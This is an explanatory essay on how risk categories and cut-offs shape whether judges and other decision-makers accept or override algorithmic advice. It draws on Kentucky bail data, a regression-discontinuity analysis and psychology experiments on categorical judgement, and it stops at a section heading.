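# How categories affect whether people accept or override AI recommendations

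## What it means to accept or override AI advice

Judges, doctors, loan officers and child-protection caseworkers often make decisions with advice from an algorithm, which may be anything from a checklist with points to a machine-learning model. The advice can be a number, a label such as "high risk", or an action such as "release", and the person decides whether to accept or override it. Research on human–AI decision-making tries to establish when people follow such advice too readily and when they follow it too little. Few researchers have directly tested whether it matters that the advice is a category instead of an exact estimate.

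*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how Kentucky judges set bail between 2011 and 2013, in telephone calls that contained all the parts of a decision to accept or override advice. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer called a judge, described the defendant and the alleged incident, and could add a prediction such as "moderate risk". The judge, who never saw the defendant, then had a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to be released before trial.

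### From points to a decision

The judge heard a level of "low", "moderate" or "high", but not the point total behind it. The officer calculated that total from twelve yes-or-no questions, which McKay (2025) reprints with their points in *Who decides?*. A new charge while an earlier case was pending added seven points. A history of drug or alcohol abuse added two, as did a past misdemeanour conviction. The total could range from 0 to 24, with 0 to 5 counted as "low", 6 to 13 as "moderate" and 14 to 24 as "high".

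A defendant with a pending case (7 points), an earlier failure to appear in court (2), a misdemeanour conviction (2) and a drug history (2) scores 13 points, which is rated "moderate". A second defendant with no settled local address, a misdemeanour conviction and a drug history scores 6 points, which is also rated "moderate". If the first defendant had also lacked a verified means of support, one more point would have changed the rating to "high".

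The total is a prediction, or score, which estimates how likely an outcome is, in this case a new arrest or a missed court date. "Moderate" is a category label, a named band of scores. A cut-off is the score at which one label changes to the next, and coarsening means replacing exact scores with a few bands. A recommendation names an action, and the decision is what the judge then does.

Kentucky already had risk scores and labels in June 2011, when a new state law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The law made no recommendation for people at high risk, and the scoring did not change. Albright calls a recommendation a "normative mapping from predictions to actions", and in Kentucky that mapping depended on where the legislature drew the line. About 90% of cases fell below its line at 14 points, but judges had been granting release without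 money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a line at 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing, and that a line at 2 would have recommended release less often than they granted it. A defendant with six points gets a recommendation of release under the 14-point line and none under the other two, although the prediction is the same.

Labels are just as movable. Until 18 March 2011 Kentucky called a total of 13 "high"; from that day it called 13 "moderate". (The state revised some of the questions and weights at the same time, so a 13 before and a 13 after do not describe quite the same person.)

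Elsewhere, officials have openly separated scoring a defendant from deciding what to recommend. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool that Kentucky adopted in 2013, does not by itself recommend release or detention. Advancing Pretrial's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* asks local policymakers to write their own table matching scores with conditions of release. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* has a table that assigns each combination of two scores, both from 1 to 6, to one of five risk levels. A flag for violence moves a defendant up one level. Another city could use the same tool and assign a different risk level to the same two scores.

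### Why agreement proves little

A person accepts a recommendation by deciding as it proposes and overrides it by deciding otherwise. In Kentucky, a judge could override a recommendation by saying just a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone. Strictly, both terms apply only when there is a recommendation. A judge who hears only "high risk" and releases the defendant anyway has discounted a prediction but has not overridden a recommendation, because no action was proposed.

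Over-reliance means following the system's advice when the person should not have, and under-reliance means rejecting or discounting it when the person should have followed it. Both definitions depend on what counts as "following", which is hard to determine because a judge who releases a defendant in line with the recommendation might have done the same without it.

How often decisions match AI advice can greatly overstate how much people rely on it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which chance determined whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, together with a recommendation of either cash bail or release without a deposit. In the 948 hearings where the judge had the recommendation, the decision matched it 75.5% of the time. In the other 943 hearings, where the judge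 received neither, the decision matched what the system would have recommended 69.9% of the time. Seeing the advice therefore increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

To tell whether a person accepted or overrode AI advice, we have to compare the decision they made after seeing the recommendation with the one they would have made without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) name the four possible results of this comparison in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*.

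| Type of decision | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | Matches it | Matches it |
| Never aligned | Departs from it | Departs from it |
| Yielding | Departs from it | Matches it |
| Contrarian | Matches it | Departs from it |

The advice changed the decision only in the last two rows. Wang and Baiocchi's estimates assume that contrarian decisions do not occur. Under that assumption, the Dane County figures can be found by subtraction: about 70% of decisions were always aligned, 6% were yielding and 24% were never aligned. In the hearings where advice was given, it therefore caused roughly one in thirteen of the decisions that agreed with it.

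The estimate of how often the judge yielded depends on this assumption. If the judge reacted against the recommendation in 4% of cases, yielding would have to be near 10% to produce the same totals, and the agreement rates could not reveal this. It is also impossible to identify the particular hearings in which the judge yielded, because the judge decided each case only once. The judge received the scores and the recommendation together, so the experiment cannot show which of them influenced the decisions.

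In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) offer a second way to classify people, based on how they would respond to each of two possible recommendations compared with their "active decision", the one they make when the system recommends nothing. Some people comply with both recommendations and some ignore both. Others defy both, or change their active decision whichever recommendation they receive. McLaughlin and Spiess set aside the last two patterns by assuming that a recommendation can only push a person towards the action it names, which is reasonable unless the system is so badly designed that doing the opposite makes sense.

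Their version shows a difference that the table doesn't. When a system recommends hiring a candidate whom two managers already like, one manager might ignore the system, while the other would have rejected the candidate if the system had advised it. Both decisions are "always aligned", so a high share of such decisions doesn't prove independent judgement. The types also describe decisions rather than people's characters. Wang and Baiocchi allow the type to change with experience, so a doctor might follow a system's first alert and dismiss the fiftieth.

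In the laboratory, researchers usually measure reliance more directly by asking for an answer, showing the advice, and asking again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found that 20 used this two-step procedure, which allows a stricter count of over-reliance and under-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as abandoning a correct first answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance, which it calls "incorrect self-reliance", as keeping a wrong first answer despite correct advice. When the first answer already matches the advice, researchers can't infer anything about reliance.

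Ten of the 22 experiments used an older scheme, which considers only the advice and the final answer. It counts people as over-relying if they started with a wrong answer, received advice that was also wrong, and kept their answer. The stricter scheme excludes such cases, so two experiments can report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI systems, uses the stricter scheme and reports low rates of both errors. Wrong advice misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice. These percentages have different bases, so they do not show which error led to more wrong answers.

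### Judging by results and judging by the odds

The "should" in the two definitions is usually taken to mean that a person should follow advice that turns out to be correct and reject advice that turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and argue against it. Under their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, a person should follow the system when it can be expected to do better than the person would alone.

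Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications that are identical in everything the bank can see. The system recommends approving all of them, and 90 of the borrowers eventually repay. Graded by outcome, a loan officer who approves all 100 has relied on the system appropriately 90 times and over-relied on it 10 times. Graded by strategy, all 100 acceptances are appropriate if the officer's own judgement on such loans is right only 60% of the time, because the system is right more often. If the officer instead refuses ten applicants on a hunch, on average one of them would have defaulted and nine would have repaid. Grading by outcome counts the one correct refusal as a good override, even though it was luck.

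Fok and Weld add an example that shows why grading reliance by outcome is a poor measure of decision quality. Avery is right 80% of the time at a task, Blake 50%, and their AI system 10%, but both people can tell perfectly when the system is right. Each accepts its correct answers and works alone otherwise. Avery ends up 82% accurate and Blake 55%, although both relied on the system almost flawlessly when judged by outcome.

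I find no fault in the argument against outcome grading as a verdict on the person.

The alternative is also difficult to apply, because expected accuracy depends on which cases one averages over. Fok and Weld list several possibilities: the system's whole record, its record on cases with these particular features, or its record when it gives this particular answer. If a system is almost never wrong when its answer is yes, a person should accept a yes quickly but examine a no closely. Categories limit this choice. A Kentucky judge who heard "moderate" could at best know how defendants with 6 to 13 points behave on average. The best policy for that group may be a poor one for a defendant with 13 points, and the judge had no way to notice.

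Judges' decisions to accept or override AI advice are also hard to evaluate by outcome. If a judge sets cash bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. Outcomes can therefore reveal a mistaken release but not a needlessly harsh override.

### Where categories enter

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other available information, including correct information that contradicts it. Some researchers use the term as a synonym for over-reliance, but automation bias is only one possible cause of over-reliance.

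Algorithm aversion is reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice even when following it would improve the decision. People may trust their own ability more, or they may discount the system after seeing it make early mistakes.

A category effect is a change in judgement that comes from the group someone puts a case or option in, when the underlying facts stay the same. It requires no particular attitude to machines, and it can work in both directions at once. The word "moderate" might make a judge too lenient with the defendant who has 13 points and too severe with the one who has 6.

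Categories can affect the judge's decision in four ways, and all four are present in the Kentucky call. The most visible is the label, since "moderate" and "high" may sound further apart than 13 and 14 points. The second is the set of options, because the judge chooses between money bail and no money bail, and a recommendation marks one of them as the expected choice. The third is the number of levels, which reduces 25 possible totals to three. The fourth is the judge's own sorting of cases. In sample calls from 2019 that Albright listened to, officers also gave the defendant's name and age, the charges and the police account of the incident, which is enough for a judge to decide what kind of case this is before giving any weight to the risk level.

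## How sorting cases into categories changes judgement

The labels "moderate" and "high" may have made Kentucky defendants with 13 and 14 points seem more different than they were. Psychologists have studied this kind of distortion since the 1960s, mostly with lines, temperatures and shopping choices instead of risk scores. Few of their experiments involve a machine, but they show how people's judgement of a quantity changes when someone divides it into categories.

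### Wider gaps between groups, narrower gaps within them

Tajfel and Wilkes (1963) asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines, each about 5% longer than the one before. For some participants, the four shorter lines were always labelled A and the four longer ones B. Others saw no labels, or labels unrelated to length. Participants whose labels matched length judged the difference in length between the longest A line and the shortest B line to be larger than the others did.

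In *Memory-Based Judgments About Multiple Categories* (Krueger and Clement, 1994), participants given meaningful labels estimated the short lines at 17.3 cm and the long lines at 22.6 cm on average, a gap of 5.3 cm. Participants without meaningful labels gave estimates 4.4 cm apart, and the true gap was just under 3.8 cm. People therefore exaggerated the difference even without meaningful labels, and the labels added about 0.9 cm.

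The evidence that categories make their members seem more alike was weaker at first. Participants given meaningful labels did not judge neighbouring lines in the same group to be closer in length than other participants did, though Tajfel and Wilkes reported signs that these lines came to look more alike as people gained experience with the labels. Later studies did find the effect.

Researchers have also had trouble reproducing the original result, though *On the Role of Familiarity with Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation* reports a successful replication with Belgian and American participants. The effect was stronger when participants answered in unfamiliar units (inches for Belgians, centimetres for Americans), so people seem to rely on the category more when they are unsure of the quantity. Livingston, Andrews and Harnad (1998), in *Categorical Perception Effects Induced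 by Category Learning*, found no effect in their first experiment, where the items varied along only one dimension, as risk scores do. In their next two experiments, they found that items within a category came to seem more alike.

Months, for example, divide gradual changes in temperature into categories. Krueger and Clement asked 177 students to estimate the average high and low temperatures in Providence, Rhode Island, on 48 days of the year. The researchers then compared the estimates for pairs of days eight days apart, some in the same month and some in neighbouring months. Most students (85%) estimated bigger changes between months than within them. The real temperatures showed no such pattern.

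People might produce this result by pushing cases apart at the boundary, or by pulling every case towards the middle of its category, which would also leave a gap at the boundary. Krueger and Clement's second experiment, with 188 students, separated the two explanations. Some students estimated temperatures for ten days in each of March, April and May. Their estimates differed by an average of 2.7°F between the last day of one month and the first day of the next, and by 0.7°F between neighbouring days in the same month. The real differences were about 1°F in both cases. Other students estimated days from a single month, and the researchers found no such jump when they put those students' answers side by side.

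Krueger and Clement measured how much each student underestimated the differences between mid-month days, and used this to predict the same student's estimates for the days next to the boundary between months. The predictions held, and the shift in estimates towards the middle of each month was enough to account for the whole jump at the boundary.

### How one distortion causes opposite mistakes

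Suppose a system scores cases from 0 to 100, and calls those below 50 "low" and the rest "high". The low cases have an average score of 30 and the high cases an average of 70. A caseworker sees the score and the label, and forms an impression that mixes the score with the average for its category:

perceived risk = 0.6 × score + 0.4 × category average

The weights are invented, but the formula has the form that the temperature experiment supports.

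| Score | Label | Calculation | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Low | 28.8 + 12 | 40.8 |
| 52 | High | 31.2 + 28 | 59.2 |
| 68 | High | 40.8 + 28 | 68.8 |

The 4 points between the first two cases have become 18.4, while the 16 points between the last two have shrunk to 9.6.

Whether this distortion does any harm, and whether it makes a caseworker act too readily or too reluctantly, depends on the score at which they ought to act. If a home visit is expensive and distresses the family, the right policy may be to act only above 55. A caseworker with that policy wrongly acts on the 52, because it feels like 59.2. If missing a dangerous case would be much worse than an unnecessary visit, the right policy may be to act above 45. The caseworker then wrongly ignores the 48, because it feels like 40.8.

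Under the formula, a "low" case never feels riskier than 42, and a "high" case never feels less risky than 58. Anyone whose proper threshold lies between 42 and 58 will therefore act on every "high" case and no "low" case, as if their threshold were 50. Whoever chose the cut-off has set the threshold for all of these people, perhaps without meaning to, and only a caseworker who should act at 50 makes no mistakes.

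Whether these mistakes count as over-reliance or under-reliance depends on whether the advice is the label or the score. If "high" and "low" amount to advice to act and not to act, both caseworkers over-relied, because they followed the label when they should have departed from it. If the advice is the score, the first caseworker overreacted to it and the second discounted a number that should have prompted action. A study that reports only "over-reliance" or "under-reliance" could therefore use either term for the second caseworker.

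### When a jump at the cut-off is reasonable

A caseworker who is told only whether a case is "high" or "low" can do no better than estimate 70 for every "high" case and 30 for every "low" one. The estimate therefore jumps by 40 points at the cut-off, as it should. The caseworker is still likely to misjudge the cases at 48 and 52, but the mistakes come from the coarse label rather than from faulty reasoning.

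Categorical thinking means letting a label change one's judgement of a case even when one already knows the score. To test for it, researchers have to show people the exact score and see whether their decisions still jump at the cut-off. A jump among people who saw only the label is not evidence of categorical thinking, because they may be responding sensibly to coarse information.

The person must also have taken in the score, because an unread score makes no difference. And the label must have no consequences of its own. Kentucky's 2011 law, for example, recommended release for a defendant with 13 points but made no recommendation for one with 14, so a judge who knew both scores could still have had a reason to treat the two defendants differently.

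The temperature experiments don't meet this standard. The students had no weather records to consult, so the month was a useful clue when they tried to remember how warm 2 April usually is.

### Choices with the exact number in view

*The Categorization of Continuous Attributes* (Wang, 2024) comes much closer. In seven experiments, Wang showed participants exact values beside the labels and told them where each cut-off lay.

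In the first experiment, 193 people chose between two studio flats. One was 500 square feet and 4 miles from the city centre, and the other was 400 square feet and 2 miles away. Some participants read that a rental website called flats "large" above 450 square feet and "close" within 5 miles. With these cut-offs, both flats were "close", but only the bigger one was "large". For the rest, the cut-offs were 350 square feet and 3 miles, which made both flats "large" and only the nearer one "close". Under the first set of cut-offs, 61% of participants chose the bigger flat, compared with 29% under the second.

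The instructions had asked for a flat that was as large and as close as possible, so the labels might have appealed to people only because they repeated those words. In the next experiment, Wang therefore replaced the words with two shades of blue and had people choose between a yoghurt with less fat and one with less sugar. Without colours, 35.8% chose the yoghurt with less fat. That share rose to 64.2% when the colours separated the yoghurts by fat, and fell to 19.1% when they separated them by sugar.

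A third experiment used real money. Participants chose between a lottery with a 16% chance of winning 50 cents, worth 8 cents on average, and one with a 26% chance of winning 25 cents, worth 6.5 cents on average. When the cut-offs made only the first lottery's prize "high", 71.7% chose that lottery, compared with 41.2% when the cut-offs made only the second lottery's chance of winning "high". A cautious person could reasonably prefer either lottery, but moving a cut-off is not a good reason to switch between them.

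Shoppers may, however, treat a shop's cut-off as expert advice about how much noise or fat is too much. To test this, Wang had some of the 402 participants in a fifth experiment pick letters at random, and told them that the letters set the cut-offs for noise and electricity use in air conditioners. Among participants who simply received the cut-offs, the share choosing the more efficient model ranged from 2.2% to 65.2%, depending on where the cut-offs fell. Among those who had picked letters, it ranged from 11.8% to 59.1%. Making the cut-offs look arbitrary reduced the effect by only about a quarter.

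The experiment most comparable to a risk score sorted cupcakes by a single quantity, calories. Wang told 300 people who were supposedly limiting their calories that one bakery used red labels for cupcakes with at least 140 calories, another used them from 160, and both used green for anything lower. Each participant then saw one bakery's menu, with cupcakes of 110, 130, 150, 170 and 190 calories. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their likelihood of buying the 150-calorie cupcake at 4.95 when its label was green and 4.24 when it was red. They knew its calorie count and that the other bakery would have used the other colour.

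The difference between the two menus came from that one cupcake, roughly as the caseworker's formula would predict. Moving the cut-off from 140 to 160 calories changes the average of the cupcake's category from 170 to 130, which lowers the cupcake's perceived calories by 16. The perceived calories of the other four cupcakes change by only 4 each.

These experiments are the best evidence here that labels can affect people who know the exact value. They don't show how a judge or doctor would respond, because the participants were members of the public making small, mostly imaginary purchases, and nobody recommended anything to them. Wang also expects the effect to weaken when people have a reason to compare items within a category, as they would with a ranked list. The effect differs from partition dependence, where people's choices depend on how the options are grouped, because the options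 in these experiments never changed.

### Cases that might belong to either group

Wang's participants knew each item's category, but a judge who hears a police account of an incident often has to guess what kind of case it is, and may then reason as if the guess were certain.

Murphy, Ross and other psychologists have tested this with stories about ambiguous people. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* (Chen, Ross and Murphy, 2014) describes one in which a stranger at a house is most likely an estate agent. In one version he might instead be a cable repair worker, and in another a burglar. Participants estimated how likely he was to pay attention to how sturdy the doors were. A burglar is more likely to do so than a repair worker, so estimates should have been higher in the burglar version. In most conditions they were no higher, because people predicted his behaviour as if he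 were certainly an estate agent.

Chen, Ross and Murphy wanted to know whether people do the same when they have to choose an action. In one of their stories, a professor is about to meet a student and cannot remember whether the student's subject is science (65% likely) or business (35%). The professor can bring one of two books. Smith's book is useful to 65% of science students but only 3% of business students, while Jones's is useful to 41% and 78%. Anyone who thinks only about the likeliest category will bring Smith. Weighing both categories gives a different answer:

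- Smith: 0.65 × 65% + 0.35 × 3% = 43%
- Jones: 0.65 × 41% + 0.35 × 78% = 54%

In stories like this, the 72 participants picked the better option 55.9% of the time, so the single-category habit was far from universal. In other stories, the likelier category had a probability of 90% or more, which made the equivalent of Smith the right choice, but participants picked the equivalent of Jones 24.3% of the time. A second pair of experiments added a third option and made participants state the probabilities correctly before choosing. In those experiments, participants picked the better option 70.4% of the time in the first kind of story and the equivalent of Jones 33.5% of the time in the second.

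Many participants, it seems, were averaging whatever numbers they could see, including numbers for a category they had just described as very unlikely. By subtracting the second rate from the first, Chen, Ross and Murphy estimate that people properly combined the categories in only about a third of the uncertain cases. They suspect that the table of probabilities on the screen encouraged the averaging, since earlier studies that relied on pictures or stories had mostly found people using one category. (Asking participants to name the likeliest category first made no significant difference here, although in earlier prediction studies it had encouraged them to ignore the other one.)

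If that suspicion is right, people's mistakes will depend on how they receive the facts. A judge who hears a description over the telephone may settle on one kind of case and forget the alternative, while a doctor who reads a table of possible diagnoses may give too much weight to an unlikely one.

### Sentencing before and after a twentieth birthday

*Happy Birthday, Go to Jail* (Campbell, 2023) tested the effect of an age category on judges' sentencing decisions, where the stakes are much higher and no AI is involved. People don't change much overnight when they turn 20, but they stop being teenagers. Campbell used Pennsylvania court records from 1998 to compare offenders sentenced shortly before that birthday with those sentenced shortly after. The main estimate draws on 37,543 proceedings and gives most weight to those closest to the birthday. Offenders had a 47.5% chance of being sentenced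 to incarceration just before the birthday, and the chance was 3.5 percentage points higher just after it (standard error 1.5 points). Campbell found no detectable change in sentence length.

The estimates for the 19th, 21st and 22nd birthdays were small and not statistically significant. A judge who knew offenders' ages only in whole years would have had as much reason to change course at 19 or 21 as at 20, so rounding is unlikely to explain the effect. Campbell calls it left-digit bias, the tendency to pay most attention to the first digit of a number. But the first digit also changes at 30, where the estimate was a statistically insignificant fall of 2.6 points, so the word "teenager" may matter more than the digit.

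Campbell also looked for signs that judges were making the distinction deliberately. Judges were no more likely to cite mitigating or aggravating circumstances, or to depart from the sentencing guidelines, on one side of the birthday than on the other. Lawyers arguing that a client was young would have had at least as much reason to cite the client's age at the time of the offence, but Campbell found no significant jump when using that age instead.

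The result is suggestive but not secure. Offenders just over 20 had slightly worse prior-record scores than those just under 20, which should not happen if the groups differ only by a few days of age. Adjusting for this difference lowers the main estimate from 4.6 points to 3.5, but the groups may also have differed in ways the records don't show. When Campbell fitted curves instead of straight lines to the data on either side of the birthday, the main estimate fell to 3.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. The records also contain exact dates of birth, but they don't show whether judges worked out that an offender was a few days short of 20.

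Campbell uses an economic model of "coarse thinking" by Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2008) to explain the jump. In the model, people sort situations into groups and reason the same way about everything in a group. A judge who believes that teenagers are less responsible for their actions would be as lenient with someone a day short of 20 as with someone who had just turned 18, and would withdraw that leniency the next day. In the caseworker's formula, the extreme form of coarse thinking would put all the weight on the category average and none on the score, so the 48 would feel like 30 and the 52 like 70.

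Campbell treats coarse thinking as a form of rational inattention, the idea that people with limited attention must choose which information to process. A judge cannot investigate everything about an offender's background, but can see at once whether the offender is a teenager.

### Whether categories are worth their errors

If attention is scarce, thinking in categories may be sensible, and it can even make judgements more accurate. In 2000 Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea proposed the category adjustment model of how people estimate things they remember inexactly. Duffy and Smith, in *On the Category Adjustment Model*, describe the predicted estimate as a weighted average of the imperfect memory and the mean of the group, the same form as the caseworker's formula. This weighting biases estimates towards the group's mean but reduces random error, and Duffy (2006) explains that this makes estimates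 more accurate on average.

Researchers still dispute how well the model describes people's behaviour, but there is evidence that such adjustments can help. In the four experiments of *Estimating stimuli from contrasting categories*, people estimated the sizes of squares from two sets and cut off their estimates at the boundary between the sets. This exaggerated the differences between the sets, but the estimates were more accurate on average than unadjusted ones. *The influence of categories on perception* (2009) similarly argues that a listener who hears vowels through noise does best to shift them towards the typical sound of their category.

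Using the category average helps more when a person's memory of the case is less accurate. Let V be the variance of cases around their category's average, and N the variance of the errors in the person's memory. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the best weight to put on the memory is V / (V + N), with the rest on the category average. The caseworker's weights of 0.6 on memory and 0.4 on the average would be ideal if N were two-thirds of V. But when the score is on the screen, the caseworker doesn't have to remember it, so N is zero. All the weight should then go on the score, and any pull towards the category average adds error.

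The score is an uncertain estimate of what a person will do. That may be a good reason to move it towards the average for all comparable people, but it doesn't justify a jump at 50. Sharing a label with cases in the nineties doesn't make a case with a score of 52 any riskier. The system works out the label from the score, so someone who knows the score learns nothing more about the case from the label.

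A better defence of the labels is that they save effort. A caseworker with a hundred files may do well to rely on them and spend the time on something else. This does no harm if the cut-off is at the score where the caseworker ought to act, but it does more harm the further the cut-off is from that score. In Kentucky the gap may have been large, since the legislature set its cut-off well above the one that would have matched judges' existing practice.

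## Risk labels in court and the jump at the cut-off

A Kentucky defendant with 13 points and another with 14 had almost the same predicted risk, but the judge heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other. Researchers can seldom run experiments in real courts, so they study labels by comparing defendants like these. If judges treated the two very differently, and nothing else distinguished them, something about the cut-off must have mattered.

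Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity. They plot how often judges made a decision, such as release without money bail, at each score. They fit one line to the rates just below the cut-off and another to the rates just above it, then measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off. They need the lines because release usually becomes rarer as scores rise, so comparing only 13 with 14 would mix that gradual trend with the jump. Campbell's study of sentences around the twentieth birthday used the same method, with age in place of a score.

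The gap measures the effect of the cut-off only if nothing else that matters to the judge changes abruptly at the same score. It also applies only to cases near the cut-off, so a jump at 14 points does not show how judges treat defendants with 2 or 22 points.

### Two cut-offs, before and after a law

Albright applied the method to about 131,000 bail decisions that Kentucky's district judges made between 18 March 2011 and 30 June 2013, a period when the scoring stayed the same. The court records listed each defendant's risk level but not the points, so Albright calculated the totals from the answers to the twelve questions. The data include only the first bail decision in each case. They leave out offences for which police were to issue a citation instead of making an arrest under the 2011 law, because the loss of those cases from the courts would have changed the mix of defendants.

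The law took effect on 8 June 2011, and Albright measured the jump at both cut-offs before and after that date. Each figure is the rate at which judges granted release without money bail just below the cut-off minus the rate just above it, in percentage points.

| Cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

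The recommendation was the same on both sides of the lower cut-off. Before the law there was no recommendation, and afterwards the law recommended release for everyone with 5 or 6 points. Albright therefore treats the 9.9-point jump as the effect of hearing "low" instead of "moderate". The increase in the jump from 7.9 to 9.9 points was not statistically significant.

Three things change at the upper cut-off. The label goes from "moderate" to "high", and after June 2011 the recommendation of release disappears. The share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction also rises abruptly, from around 40% to 60%, which gives judges a separate reason to demand money. The 12.7-point jump combines all three influences, but only two of them existed before the law, so Albright subtracts the earlier jump from the later one:

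- After the law: recommendation + label + felony convictions = 12.7
- Before the law: label + felony convictions = 6.5
- Difference: recommendation = 6.2

After the law, judges released without money bail only 16% of defendants who scored 14 points, so an extra 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%.

The subtraction works only if the label and the felony convictions had the same influence on judges in both periods. The rise in felony convictions at 14 points was nearly identical before and after the law, which is reassuring. The estimate of the earlier jump is less certain than that of the later one, because Albright had less than three months of cases from before the law and two years from after it.

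### Judges who had not heard the label before

From June 2011, the law also required officers to mention the risk level in their telephone call to the judge, which had previously been optional. Some judges may have become more lenient towards "moderate" defendants because they were hearing the word for the first time, and the 6.2 points would include their reaction.

Albright used the lower cut-off to estimate how often this happened. If judges had always heard the label, the jump there should have been the same size before and after the law. It was 7.9 points before and 9.9 after, a ratio of 0.80, so Albright infers that judges had been using the label in about 80% of cases. This assumes that they used it equally often at both cut-offs, and that the judges who had not been hearing it reacted to it like those who had.

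Let L be the full effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and F the effect of the felony convictions. The two jumps at the upper cut-off then become:

- Before the law: 0.80 × L + F = 6.5
- After the law: recommendation + L + F = 12.7

Two equations cannot settle three unknowns, but they do set limits. Suppose that neither a "high" label nor a felony record ever makes a judge more lenient, so that L and F cannot be negative. If the felony convictions had no effect, L would be 6.5 / 0.80, or 8.1 points, which leaves 4.6 for the recommendation. If the label had no effect, the felony convictions would account for all 6.5 points of the earlier jump, which leaves 6.2. The recommendation therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40%. (In a version from November 2024, Albright had put the increase at 40%.)

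The lower limit depends heavily on the 80% figure, which comes from a difference that was not statistically significant. If judges had used the label in only half of the earlier cases, L could be as large as 13 points, and the recommendation might have had no effect. The equations also barely constrain the effect of the word "high", which could be anywhere from zero to 8.1 points. The lower cut-off is therefore much better evidence about labels than the upper one.

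In addition to examining the jump at the cut-off, Albright estimated the recommendation's effect by comparing changes over time for defendants at low or moderate risk with changes for those at high risk, a method known as differences-in-differences. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among the low and moderate cases, from 31%, while the high-risk cases showed no similar increase. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

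The most informative group is people arrested for a misdemeanour who had a score of zero. Judges could easily tell that they were low-risk, so hearing the label added little. Yet before the law, judges had demanded money bail from about a third of them. After the law, release without money bail rose in this group too, by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%. Newly heard labels are unlikely to have caused that rise.

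Assuming the law led no judge to go against its recommendation, these figures also show how often it led judges to follow the recommendation. In low and moderate cases, about 31% of decisions would have matched the recommendation without the law, 15% matched because of the law, and 54% still departed from the recommendation. The law therefore caused about a third of the decisions that matched its recommendation, compared with roughly one in thirteen in Dane County.

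### Fear of blame or a change in perceived risk

A judge who knew a defendant's label could work out the recommendation from it, so the recommendation added no information. Albright argues that if judges used recommendations only as predictions, those who already knew the labels should have decided cases as they had before. Albright proposes instead that the recommendation reduced their liability, meaning the blame they could expect if a lenient decision went wrong.

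In Albright's model, a judge who demands money risks keeping someone in jail, and a judge who doesn't risks blame if the defendant misses court or commits another offence. The model assumes that judges escape blame for misconduct after they have demanded money, because their severity then looks justified. A judge demands money if:

chance of jail × cost of jailing < chance of misconduct × blame for a lenient mistake

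Suppose that half of the defendants who receive money bail stay in jail, and that the judge puts the cost of jailing someone at 2. The left side is then 1. If the defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct and the blame for a lenient mistake is 10, the right side is 2, so the judge demands money. Now the legislature recommends release. If the defendant offends, the judge can point to the law, and the blame falls to 4. The right side becomes 0.8 and the judge releases the defendant, whose chance of misconduct is still 20%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

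A category effect would instead change the judge's estimate of the risk. If "high" sounds much worse than "moderate", a judge might think that a defendant with 14 points has a 30% chance of misconduct when the facts support 20%. The judge would then require money bail because the defendant seems more dangerous, even if the expected blame for a mistake stayed the same. A single bail decision isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart, because it shows only which side of the inequality was larger.

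Albright's comparisons partly distinguish these explanations. The labels kept their meaning in June 2011, but judges still became more lenient with low and moderate cases, so a distortion from the labels alone cannot explain the change. This is especially clear in the misdemeanour cases with zero points. The protection that judges get from following a recommendation cannot explain the jump at the lower cut-off, because the recommendation was the same on both sides and judges still treated "low" defendants more leniently.

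A broader form of the liability explanation might account for the jump at the cut-off, because labels can attract blame by themselves. Albright quotes a school therapist who worried about ignoring a label and found it hard to imagine letting someone go after a tool had rated them high risk. Similarly, a judge might expect more criticism for releasing a "moderate" defendant who reoffends than for releasing a "low" one, even if the judge believes the two are equally dangerous.

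The argument that the recommendation conveyed no new prediction also has a gap. Kentucky's labels ranked defendants but didn't show how many "moderate" defendants went on to miss court or face another arrest. When the legislature recommended release for the whole group, a judge might reasonably have concluded that "moderate" meant safer than it sounded. Other judges may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or avoided the small effort of giving a reason for an override. Any of these responses would have raised leniency for low- and moderate-risk cases and left high-risk cases unchanged, as Albright's model also predicts.

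Albright's direct evidence for the liability explanation is mostly anecdotal. New York judges reportedly said routinely in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a man who had received low bail committed a lethal crime, some people called for the district attorney's removal, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment. Albright also cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Fear of blame could explain this, but the arrest could also have made crime seem more likely to the judges.

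Interviews give the idea some support but complicate it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts and finds that they invoked risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions while they dealt with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A score can evidently protect a severe judge as well as a lenient one. If judges choose when to mention the score, some decisions that seem to follow it may be ones they had already made for other reasons.

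### When a judge hears only the label

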